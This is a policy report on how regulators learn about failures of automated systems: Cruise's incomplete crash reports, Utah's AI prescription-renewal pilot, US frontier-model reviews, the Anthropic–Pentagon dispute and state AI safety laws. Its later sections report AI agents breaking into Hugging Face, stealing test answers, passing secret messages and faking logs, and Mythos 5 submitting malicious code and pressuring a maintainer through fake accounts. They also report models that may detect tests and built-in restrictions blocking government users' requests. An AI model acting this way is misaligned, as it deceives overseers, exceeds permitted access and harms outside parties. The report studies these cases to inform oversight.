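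In California, where Cruise operated in 2023, robotaxi companies needed permission from two authorities. When a company applied to the Department of Motor Vehicles to deploy its cars, it described their operational design domain and certified that they could not drive themselves outside it. The Public Utilities Commission decided separately whether the company could carry paying passengers.

The federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes involving automated cars since 2021. Under the order in force in 2023, a company had to report a serious crash within a day of learning about it and update the report later. NHTSA publishes the reports, but a company could ask it to keep three items confidential: the software version, the written account of the crash, and whether the car was inside its operational design domain. A reader could learn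 that a car had hit a cyclist without learning whether the company had declared that street and that weather safe for it. Companies have a fair case for protecting details of their software, but it is harder to see why a competitor would gain much from knowing that a car was outside its limits.

The federal reports count crashes but not miles, so NHTSA would need the companies' mileage to compare their crash rates.

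### What Cruise told officials

On 2 October 2023 a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman and knocked her into the path of a car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The car hit her and stopped. According to Bend Bulletin's *Cruise admits to filing false report to sway federal probe*, the car's detection system did not sense that she was underneath, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet. She had life-threatening injuries and later reached a multimillion-dollar settlement with GM.

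A human driver caused the first part of the crash, and Cruise's software caused the dragging. Cruise's staff briefed officials the next day. According to Cruise's summary of a review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, staff played, or tried to play, a 45-second video that included the dragging, but did not mention the dragging aloud. Fortune (2024) reports that the company believed California regulators had seen the whole video, and later discovered that streaming problems had prevented them from doing so. The Verge (2024) reports that the video shown to federal investigators did not include the dragging. Whatever officials saw, staff did not tell them about the dragging, which was the most important fact about Cruise's own system. The written report that Cruise sent NHTSA the day after the crash also left it out.

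Cruise could have corrected the record within days. Instead, it kept sharing "incomplete facts and video", according to the review quoted in ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*.

The dragging came to light when employees later gave officials video of it. Cruise also mentioned it in a report to NHTSA 30 days after the crash. By then California had suspended the company's driverless permit (Rogerson, 2024, *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*). The fullest account came from the law firm, which interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed more than 200,000 documents. Cruise published the firm's report in January 2024. According to Cruise's filing with the Public Utilities Commission, a judge had ordered the company to attach the report to its request for a settlement.

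The review was unusually candid about Cruise's management, but Cruise and GM were paying for it. Smith (2024), a law professor, pointed out that it documents Cruise's internal discussions at length and contains nothing about GM's. The review also concluded that the evidence so far did not establish that Cruise had set out to mislead regulators. That November, Cruise admitted to giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). Both can be true, because the review's conclusion focused on the spoken briefings and the admission concerned a written report. Still, an official who had read only the review would have formed a more favorable view of Cruise's conduct than one who also knew about the admission.

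NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million in September 2024 over its incomplete reports. In November the company agreed to pay a further $500,000 to resolve the criminal charge. Under the agreement, prosecutors put the charge on hold while Cruise cooperated and sent them annual reports. Courthouse News reports that officials attributed the fairly light punishment to the company's timely internal investigation and offer to cooperate.

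The fines totaled $2 million, which is small for a subsidiary of GM. Losing the permit probably hurt Cruise much more, because it stopped the driverless service in California. GM ended its funding of Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, citing cost and competition. Both federal penalties depended on reports that the law required companies to file. If NHTSA had relied on voluntary briefings, prosecutors would have had no false report to charge Cruise with.

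### Who chose the drugs in Utah

Utah has let an AI system renew existing prescriptions, a decision that its laws normally reserve for licensed professionals. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, created in 2024, can temporarily waive rules so that a company can test a product. Doctronic, whose chatbot answers health questions, applied to offer the renewals. The office and Doctronic signed an agreement in October 2025 (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, 2026), and the service opened in January 2026.

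A patient proves their identity, photographs the prescription label or pill bottle, and answers questions about side effects, other medicines and recent illnesses. The system checks a national database of dispensed prescriptions, then either recommends a 30-, 60- or 90-day renewal or passes the case to a physician.

Doctronic proposed the list of eligible drugs, which excluded controlled substances and injectable drugs. The signed agreement lists 192 drugs, from ordinary painkillers to blood thinners, and the system may not renew any others. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), several Utah-licensed doctors and pharmacists checked the list, and the state removed more drugs on their advice before launch.

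The state did not consult its own medical licensing board. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote in April that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live, and asked the state to suspend it. The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that a physician still approved every renewal.

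The objections still changed the list. Members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards had publicly criticised it for including flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, as well as blood thinners, steroids and a diuretic. In May the office proposed removing flecainide and adding checks for the others, such as screening questions about bleeding before each renewal of a blood thinner. Perrone (2026) reports in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that the state had removed a heart-rhythm drug by July.

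The office's description of the list was also too reassuring. The office said in its memorandum that the list excluded drugs requiring routine laboratory monitoring, but it then proposed a blood test within 30 days of the first renewal of chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug on the list.

### What evidence Utah had, and what it has now

Doctronic's evidence of accuracy came from a different task. Its application cited a study of 500 urgent-care video consultations, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases and its first diagnosis in 81%. Company scientists, including Doctronic's two founders, wrote the study, and Perrone reported in July that nobody independent had reviewed it.

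A system that is good at working out why an urgent-care patient has a sore throat could still be poor at renewals, where it might need to find out whether someone who has taken a blood thinner for a year has since developed an ulcer. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told Perrone that Utah should have demanded data on renewals before the launch and was mostly taking the company's word "on good faith".

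Utah did arrange to collect that data afterwards. Physicians review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy, and every renewal for the next 1,000 patients after the medicine has been renewed. They then review 5–10% of renewals each month. The commentary *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) lists the first stage among the pilot's meaningful safeguards.

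Every month Doctronic must report how many requests its AI accepted and denied, how often physicians agreed, and what users complained about, along with a random sample of cases. It must also report any harm from a renewal "of which Participant becomes aware". The agreement names the measures for each stage but sets no pass mark for any of them. If physicians agreed with 85% of the AI's decisions, the state would have to decide then whether that was good enough.

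Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* describe the results of the first five months. For every 1,000 requests, they work out as follows:

- The AI recommended 720 renewals. The first physician agreed with about 655 of them and wanted more information about the other 65.
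- A second physician looked at those 65 and would have approved about two thirds, which left around 22.
- The AI passed 280 requests to a physician, who thought it had been too cautious in about 87 of them.

These figures are more useful than anything Utah had before the launch, because they cover actual renewals and have a clear denominator. But they come from a small sample and from physicians who work for Doctronic. The state has started an independent review. Doctronic can also quote 97% agreement instead of 91%, but only because a second physician checked the renewals that the first had questioned. As described, the second physician did not recheck the 655 approvals, so the second check could only raise the figure.

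Comparing the AI's decisions with a physician's also fails to catch errors that both make. The physicians judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient did not mention a new kidney problem, the AI and the physician could both approve a drug that had become dangerous. The pharmacy database shows which medicines the patient collected but does not include laboratory results or doctors' notes.

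The office considered making access to full medical records a condition of renewal and decided against it. By one estimate, 22.1% of Utah adults had no primary care provider, and a strict rule would have shut many of them out. Pharmacists in most states can already give some emergency refills from dispensing records alone. The office instead recommended that Doctronic ask patients to share their records or have a free telehealth appointment, and that it record the reason if they decline. This approach protects access, which matters because people who stop taking their medicine can become seriously ill. It also leaves the reviewers without some of the facts they would need to count mistakes.

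About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported no serious safety incidents on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page, and rated disagreements between the AI and physicians as minor to moderate at worst. An outside team had deliberately attacked the system and found potential vulnerabilities. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

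It is less clear who would pay for a mistake. In its terms of service, Doctronic stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped claims at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) reports that Doctronic has a malpractice policy for its AI. It also quotes Stanford law professor Michelle Mello as saying courts have not yet settled who is responsible.

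By October 2026 Utah's programme also included pilots with Legion Health, Nolla and August AI (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*). Doctronic wants to add medicines to its own list. Mello warned in TechTarget's report that a company may change its system substantially after approval without the scrutiny it faced at the start. That risk grows if the state extends the list on evidence from the easier drugs, because renewing allergy tablets well does not show that an AI can renew insulin safely.

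### Who counts the failures, and what a false count costs

| | AI medical devices | Driverless cars | Utah's renewals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who measures failures | The maker, before sale | The company, though victims, police and other drivers may also know of a crash | Doctronic's physicians, with an independent review under way |
| Denominator | Test cases, usually chosen by the maker | Miles driven, which the federal crash reports omit | Renewal requests |
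| Possible cost of a false statement | Prosecution and action against the product | For Cruise, $2 million in federal fines; California also suspended its permit | Loss of the waiver, and whatever ordinary law imposes |

Of the three, Utah has the best count of total use, because Doctronic has to count every request, but it also has the weakest specific penalty. If Doctronic breaks its obligations, the office can ask for fuller reports and a plan to fix the problem. If the plan is inadequate, the office can end the agreement, which would also end the company's exemption from the state's licensing rules. The agreement sets no fine for a false report, though it leaves patients free to sue.

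A large penalty does little to deter a false statement that is unlikely to be discovered. A $2 million fine with a one-in-ten chance of discovery costs a company $200,000 on average. Cruise's omission was hard to hide for long because someone had been badly hurt in a public street and the car had recorded it. A patient harmed by a wrong renewal may blame the illness, and a patient whose tumour the software missed may never find out. Regulators of medical AI need to look for failures themselves because they can't count on victims to report them.

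### What carries over to general-purpose models

The FDA told Perrone that it had not authorised any AI chatbots. Doctronic's executives treat their system as part of medical practice, which the states regulate, and would not say whether they had asked the FDA for permission. Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot* describes an article on whether such a system needs FDA review before it goes on sale. Millions of people ask general-purpose chatbots about their health, and no developer has had to write indications for use covering those conversations.

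Regulators can still copy the requirement that evidence match the use, if they apply it to products instead of models. A general-purpose model has no single job to test, but a company that builds a renewal tool or a CV-ranking tool on top of one has chosen a job. The regulator can ask for evidence about that job and reject evidence about a different one. Under this rule, Doctronic's urgent-care study would not have been enough to support renewals.

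Staged review could also work for high-stakes products. Utah's first two stages cover 1,250 patients. If a regulator required that many reviewed cases for each of 30 high-stakes uses, the total would be 37,500 reviews, which a large developer could afford. A small firm might struggle to pay for the reviews for even one use, so the rule could favour the companies that already lead the market. The regulator would also have to account for frequent updates, because results for one version of a model may not hold for the next. The FDA lets device makers seek advance approval for a specific plan of changes, but the maker of a narrow device can predict its changes far better than a firm whose supplier replaces the underlying model.

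The operational design domain transfers less well to chatbots. A car can check its position against a map and stop at the edge of its permitted area. A chatbot has no equally reliable way to tell when a conversation has moved from general information to a diagnosis, because a user can get from one to the other in a single question. A developer can add a filter or train the model to refuse, but both methods will sometimes fail, and the regulator would need to know how often.

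Doctronic reported in its application to Utah that its system had handled more than 14 million chats since 2023. The state's waiver and the monthly reports cover only prescription renewals, and the agreement explicitly excludes the company's other services. If a patient uses the renewal service to continue a blood thinner, the state's figures include the request, but if the same patient asks Doctronic's free chatbot whether to stop taking the drug, the state receives no count of the question or of wrong answers to it.

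## What do governments know that developers do not?

Utah depends on Doctronic to learn how often the company's chatbot makes mistakes. In national security, though, the US government holds facts that developers would like to have. It tests models in ways that companies may not see, and it knows what soldiers and intelligence officers do with the models it buys.

### A threshold that developers may not see

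President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. It invites developers to show the government their most capable models before release. Under the order's text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a review works like this:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building is a "covered frontier model".
2. Officials assess the model's hacking abilities on a classified benchmark. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, consults other officials and decides whether the model has reached the threshold.
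3. If it has, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

Taking part is voluntary, and the order does not authorise a compulsory licence. Officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate". They also share the threshold only as appropriate, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

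A developer may therefore know neither its model's score nor the threshold. If officials tell it that a model is not covered, it learns that the score was too low, but not whether it missed the threshold by 1% or by 50%, so it cannot tell whether the next version will be covered.

Some of this secrecy is justified. Like Gray Swan, the NSA has reason to keep its test tasks out of training data, and foreign intelligence services would like to know which attacks worry it. But secrecy also makes mistakes in the test harder to find. A developer might notice that its model had cheated to get a high score, but only if officials shared the results.

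The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch errors. It proposes that government-sponsored research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI developers for money. The order requires the NSA director to consult other officials, but they all work for the same administration.

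### The unpublished framework

The order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework. The White House announced in August that they had met the deadline, but did not publish the framework.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes the framework based on accounts from people briefed on it. The framework covers only closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, that have state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but it does not clearly define either condition. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it and limits on employees' access. Officials from several agencies carry out the review, which partly answers the objection about the NSA, but under the order the NSA's director still decides which models are covered.

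The largest developers had the best chance to influence the text. Axios reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Semafor reported that these three and Meta had not seen the details before a White House briefing on 4 August. Both reports could be true if the companies saw an early draft but not the final text.

Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the companies at the briefing agreed to the arrangement. Firms that publish their models' weights were unsure whether they could submit a model at all. Some feared that customers would prefer "government-approved" closed models. A small firm could then lose business because of a rule it had never read.

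Critics with very different politics disliked the secrecy. In *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules". Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime", and Representative Lori Trahan wanted a civilian agency to do the work. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, so the reasons for keeping the benchmark secret do not explain why the White House also withheld the definitions. It still had not published them by 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026).

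### The export controls of June 2026

On the evening of 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a compulsory power to bar all foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic switched off both models for every customer, three days after Fable 5 went on sale.

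According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern, and officials had described the evidence only verbally. Anthropic understood the concern to be a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, that consisted essentially of asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. In a demonstration that Anthropic reviewed, the method found a few minor flaws that were already known, and Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. The US government had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch.

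Unnamed sources told Axios that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent the day before the directive that Anthropic's most powerful models could be jailbroken. They said Amazon had also given officials a report in which its researchers reached parts of Mythos that posed a national security threat. One source said the government had explicitly approved Fable's release.

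The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's announcement, which did not explain why. Forlini reports that officials and Anthropic had worked together on security in the meantime.

Outsiders cannot tell from these accounts how serious the flaw was. Anthropic had an interest in calling it minor, and Amazon develops competing models. Anthropic was in much the same position as a regulator facing a firm that withholds information, because it could not easily tell whether officials had strong evidence they could not share or only weak evidence. It also couldn't repair a flaw that nobody had properly described. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

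The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, pointed out that the directive named particular models. Anthropic's foreign employees could therefore still have used a more capable model that officials barely knew about.

### What the military contract excluded

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the terms. Anthropic's usage policy for the Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) was looser than its commercial policy. It allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but always excluded lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

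These exclusions existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and could not directly see how the military used the model. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot read the scores.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

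Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, drew on the company's knowledge of its product when he wrote to the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. He also argued that AI allows forms of surveillance that existing law does not address. Anthropic did not claim to know better than the military how to run an operation, and Amodei offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

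Hegseth called these concerns "understandable" but refused to give a supplier a veto. He had some reason to worry. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract barred its use in an overseas operation that was already under way. A commander needs to know whether a use is allowed before an operation starts. There is also a democratic argument for his position, because voters can remove a president but not a supplier's chief executive.

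Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised such concerns. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon hours after the government punished Anthropic. If officials followed Hegseth's order, the contracts with OpenAI and other new suppliers allow any lawful use. The other suppliers' silence is weak evidence that their models are more reliable, since these companies may never have tested their models for these uses or may have decided that the risk was the customer's responsibility.

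### Two courts, two answers

On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that might compromise government systems. In its appeal brief, Anthropic (2026) distinguishes the two laws the Pentagon relied on. The company challenged each in a different court.

| | Federal district court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington, D.C. |
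|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, by 2 to 1, 25 September 2026 |
| Main reason | The government had punished Anthropic for its criticism | The Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a security risk in Claude |
| Next step | The government was expected to appeal | Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October |

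The California judge, Rita Lin, noted that the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could access Claude after delivery. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust the company. In Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), a government lawyer attributes this distrust to a fear of "new red lines", and Anthropic's lawyer replies that the Pentagon could simply have stopped buying.

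The appeals court left the president and the defence secretary to weigh the risks. It upheld a label that keeps Claude out of the systems of the military and its contractors. Krumins and Ligon (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, list the case as still open in November.

### What is a list worth if nobody can check it?

The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Amodei did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in a strike on a school in Minab, Iran. The military's Maven targeting system reportedly ran Claude at the time. Amodei said that a human makes the final decision. An exclusion for autonomous warfare depends on how that human reviews targets, because an officer who approves each one after a two-second glance adds very little control. The military can find out how long its officers spend on each target, but Anthropic cannot.

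Justice Department lawyers told Lin that the Pentagon, for its part, cannot evaluate AI models as it would a piece of hardware because they are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque." This argument applies equally to any model that replaces Claude.

Working out how often a model will fail in the field takes both the developer's test results and the military's knowledge of field conditions. Suppose tests show that a model misidentifies 1% of vehicles in clear images and 15% in blurred ones. The developer assumes that a tenth of military images are blurred and reports an overall rate of 2.4%. If the military knows that 60% are blurred, the rate is actually 9.4%, or 94 misidentified vehicles in every 1,000 instead of 24. Lin's account of the negotiations mentions Anthropic's testing but gives no failure rate for either of the excluded uses.

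A contractual exclusion still has some value. It gives a worried officer a rule to cite, and it gives the supplier grounds to object if it learns of a breach. An "any lawful use" clause removes both and leaves the decision to a customer whose own lawyers say it cannot evaluate the model as it would other equipment. The clause settles who is in charge, which matters in a war, but it does not show whether the model works.

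The dispute may also make such information harder to get. Anthropic told its customer that its product was not good enough for a particular job, and the government then gave it a label for dangerous suppliers. Lin found that the government's measures had chilled speech. Another company that discovers a weakness in its model now has a reason to keep quiet, especially if its rivals are bidding for the same contract.

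The government may already have some useful evidence. If the Pentagon can read Claude Gov's risk scores, it could count how often users' prompts came close to an excluded use and give Anthropic the total without describing any operations.

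## Which rules and institutions get regulators better information?

Three American states have passed laws requiring the largest AI developers to give officials information they could otherwise withhold. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and Illinois followed in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, treats the three as versions of one template. Other remedies rely on outside auditors, public testers, whistleblowers, or an industry-funded regulator. Each could reveal different private information, but a company can often comply and still withhold the important part.

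### What California and New York ask for

SB 53 covers companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its requirements apply to the larger ones. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and follow it. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. New York's deadline for most incidents is 72 hours.

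The summaries on internal use cover models that outsiders have almost no other way to observe. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* reports that neither state asks for the underlying test data or logs, and that neither has an independent means of checking what a company writes. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) adds that California's summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies. A company could truthfully write that it had found weaknesses in its test environment, fixed them and judged the remaining risk low, and an official would still need the logs to learn how many times its agents had escaped.

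These laws also cover a narrow range of harm. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A developer doesn't have to report how often its model misdiagnoses patients or misjudges job applicants, so an official writing a permitted-use list for hospitals or employers would learn very little from the filings.

Companies may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. According to JD Supra's compliance guide *California SB 53*, they must describe the kind of information they removed and keep the full text for five years, so an investigator could later compare it with the public version. METR's reading of Anthropic's unredacted risk report showed that such a comparison can reveal a lot.

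### What companies have filed so far

Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53, released a Frontier Compliance Framework written for the law. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, but some still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions.

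Much less is known about the confidential filings. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, told a hearing in August 2026 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. California will not publish yearly totals of incidents and whistleblower reports until 2027, according to the software vendor ObjectSecurity. The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, bars the state from including anything that would compromise trade secrets or security. A first total of zero could mean that nothing happened or that nobody reported it.

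The published frameworks are also hard to use as a record because companies keep changing them. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected the public versions of 12 developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions. Zhu then checked whether the company's own account of each revision disclosed which commitments had changed and in which direction. The accounts did not do so for 64% of the material changes. The figure was 30% when any mention of the type of commitment affected counted as disclosure.

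Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Companies failed to identify 70% of the changes that weakened commitments, but only 52% of those that strengthened them. An AI model first coded the changes and Zhu reviewed about a third of its coding, so the exact percentages depend on one person's judgement. Many of the revisions also came before SB 53 took effect, so they cannot show how companies behave under it.

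SB 53 requires a company that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it does not require a list of the changes. A company could therefore explain why it had updated its approach to testing without mentioning that it had dropped a promise to use outside testers. Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every change. This would take companies almost no extra work, since Anthropic already publishes marked-up copies of its main safety policy.

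Stopping companies from writing vague frameworks in the first place is harder. Once the law makes a company follow its own framework, each precise promise adds a way to break the law, so a state that sets no minimum requirements gives companies a reason to promise less. Intelligibberish's *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (2026), a post on a little-known site, quotes Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode accusing OpenAI of departing from its plan for a new model and then calling the criteria ambiguous. The accusation is unproven.

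Thresholds that a company has published can still give regulators useful facts. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said in August that a coming model, Astra, had reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks, and that it had paused some internal work on the model until security was stronger. Regulators learned something specific because OpenAI had committed to a specific threshold.

### How the reporting rule handled the Hugging Face attack

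Legislators write incident-reporting rules for events like the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, but Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told the August hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain why. The three state laws define a critical safety incident identically, with four categories. Three require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer, but only if all of these are true:

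- the model used deceptive techniques to get around the developer's controls or monitoring
- this happened outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour
- it showed a materially increased catastrophic risk

Soon after the attack, Arnold and Llerena wrote that the first two conditions were arguable and the third was the hardest to meet. OpenAI's agents had stolen test answers from another company, which is far less serious than killing 50 people.

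After Snow told the hearing that the attack fell below the threshold, OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigate. In late August they reported more evidence of deception, including that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. Snow's answer might still have been right, because the third condition also had to be met, but the episode shows the flaw in the definition, which is that officials need the results of an investigation to decide whether a company must tell them anything.

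Several other routes did produce information about the attack:

| Source | What came out |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 16 July | An AI agent had broken into its systems |
| OpenAI, 21 July | Its own models had done it during an internal test |
| California's incident-reporting rule | Nothing, because officials put the attack below the threshold |
| METR and Redwood Research, by invitation | About 700 agents had joined in, and some had faked logs |
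| OpenAI's own investigation | Its training may have reinforced some of the behaviour |
| State attorneys general | A subpoena from Alabama and an investigation in California |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that during training, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings when their usual tools failed, and that OpenAI's system sometimes rewarded them for it. Even if SB 53 had applied, OpenAI could have left this out of its report, because the law requires little more than the date and a short summary.

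METR and Redwood had agreed not to examine whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated. Their review covered 18 days from 26 June, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. Outside reviewers who need a company's invitation have to accept such limits. A subpoena can obtain more information, but only after someone knows there is something to ask about.

Arnold and Llerena would lower the threshold for a brief notice, keep the stricter definition for more burdensome reports, and let officials adjust the categories and investigate. The Office of Emergency Services is reasonably worried about the volume of reports, and told Mission Local that SB 53 was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. A narrower trigger could address that worry. A duty to report whenever a model enters another organisation's system without permission would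 have covered this attack without any argument about deception, and the victim could often confirm the report.

### Auditors chosen by the company or approved by the state

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of frontier AI developers. From January 2028, a developer that earned more than $500 million in the previous year must hire an independent third party to check its compliance annually. Two law firms, Skadden (*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026) and Latham & Watkins, say California and New York have no equivalent requirement.

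An auditor can check whether a company does what it says, which a regulator cannot learn from a summary. But what the auditor finds depends on who picks the evidence. Suppose a company's framework requires an expert to approve every change to its training process, and 20 of last year's 1,000 changes went through without approval. An auditor who picks 50 changes at random has nearly a two-in-three chance of catching at least one of the 20. If the company picks the 50, the auditor may catch none.

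A vague framework also weakens the audit. If the company has promised only "appropriate" review, the auditor may have to accept all 1,000 changes. The penalties are small. According to Latham & Watkins, the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company covered by the audit rule, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. No company has yet had to undergo an audit, so the evidence comes from voluntary reviews such as METR's.

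*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes two recently signed California laws. SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations that assess AI systems for safety, and the state decides which organisations qualify. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence.

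Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark proposed a fuller version of this idea in 2023 under the name "regulatory markets". In Mehta's (2026) summary in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, governments set the outcomes they want and license private regulators, which compete to oversee developers. The approach appeals to governments short of specialists because private verifiers can pay for expertise and adapt their tests quickly. Hadfield was one of the experts who advised California's governor, Gavin Newsom, on his latest proposals.

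Competition can also reward leniency. Suppose a weak system has a 30% chance of passing any one verifier's tests, and a company can quietly approach five verifiers whose verdicts are independent. The company then has an 83% chance of getting at least one pass, and it can show the state a genuine certificate while keeping the failures to itself. To prevent this, the state would need a record of every assessment a company starts, including those it abandons, which a registry of auditors alone would not provide.

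Newsom has since gone further. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that in September 2026 he issued an order reviving parts of a stricter bill he had vetoed in 2024. The report that followed in November recommends that the state set baseline standards and require outside testing throughout a model's training, development and use. It also recommends expanding incident reporting and letting the state order an emergency shutdown. The legislature has yet to act on these recommendations.

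### A failure found by a public tester

The UK's AI Security Institute provides the best recent example of a public body discovering a failure for itself. During a hacking exercise in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 model submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

The institute then replayed the scenario and described the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published in October. Telling the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test did not lower the attack rate. When the researchers asked the model about such an attack separately, its answers often described it as harmful. Those answers would have falsely reassured a regulator who relied on them. The institute could compare the model's answers with its behavior because it had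 the model and could rerun the scenario.

The exercise ran without Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards, so the 21% failure rate Anthropic reported doesn't apply to the product customers use. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but their output more often included statements that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may come from detecting the test. The institute's own arrangements also let the model reach a stranger's project, so a public tester needs to be as careful about containment as it expects developers to be.

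Companies can limit what government testers find by controlling what they see. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* says that companies currently grant access at their own discretion, under confidentiality agreements and one release at a time. A company could let testers examine the version it is about to sell but not its internal models. Charnock and colleagues describe tests in which OpenAI and Anthropic gave more access to their safeguards and fixed weaknesses as a result.

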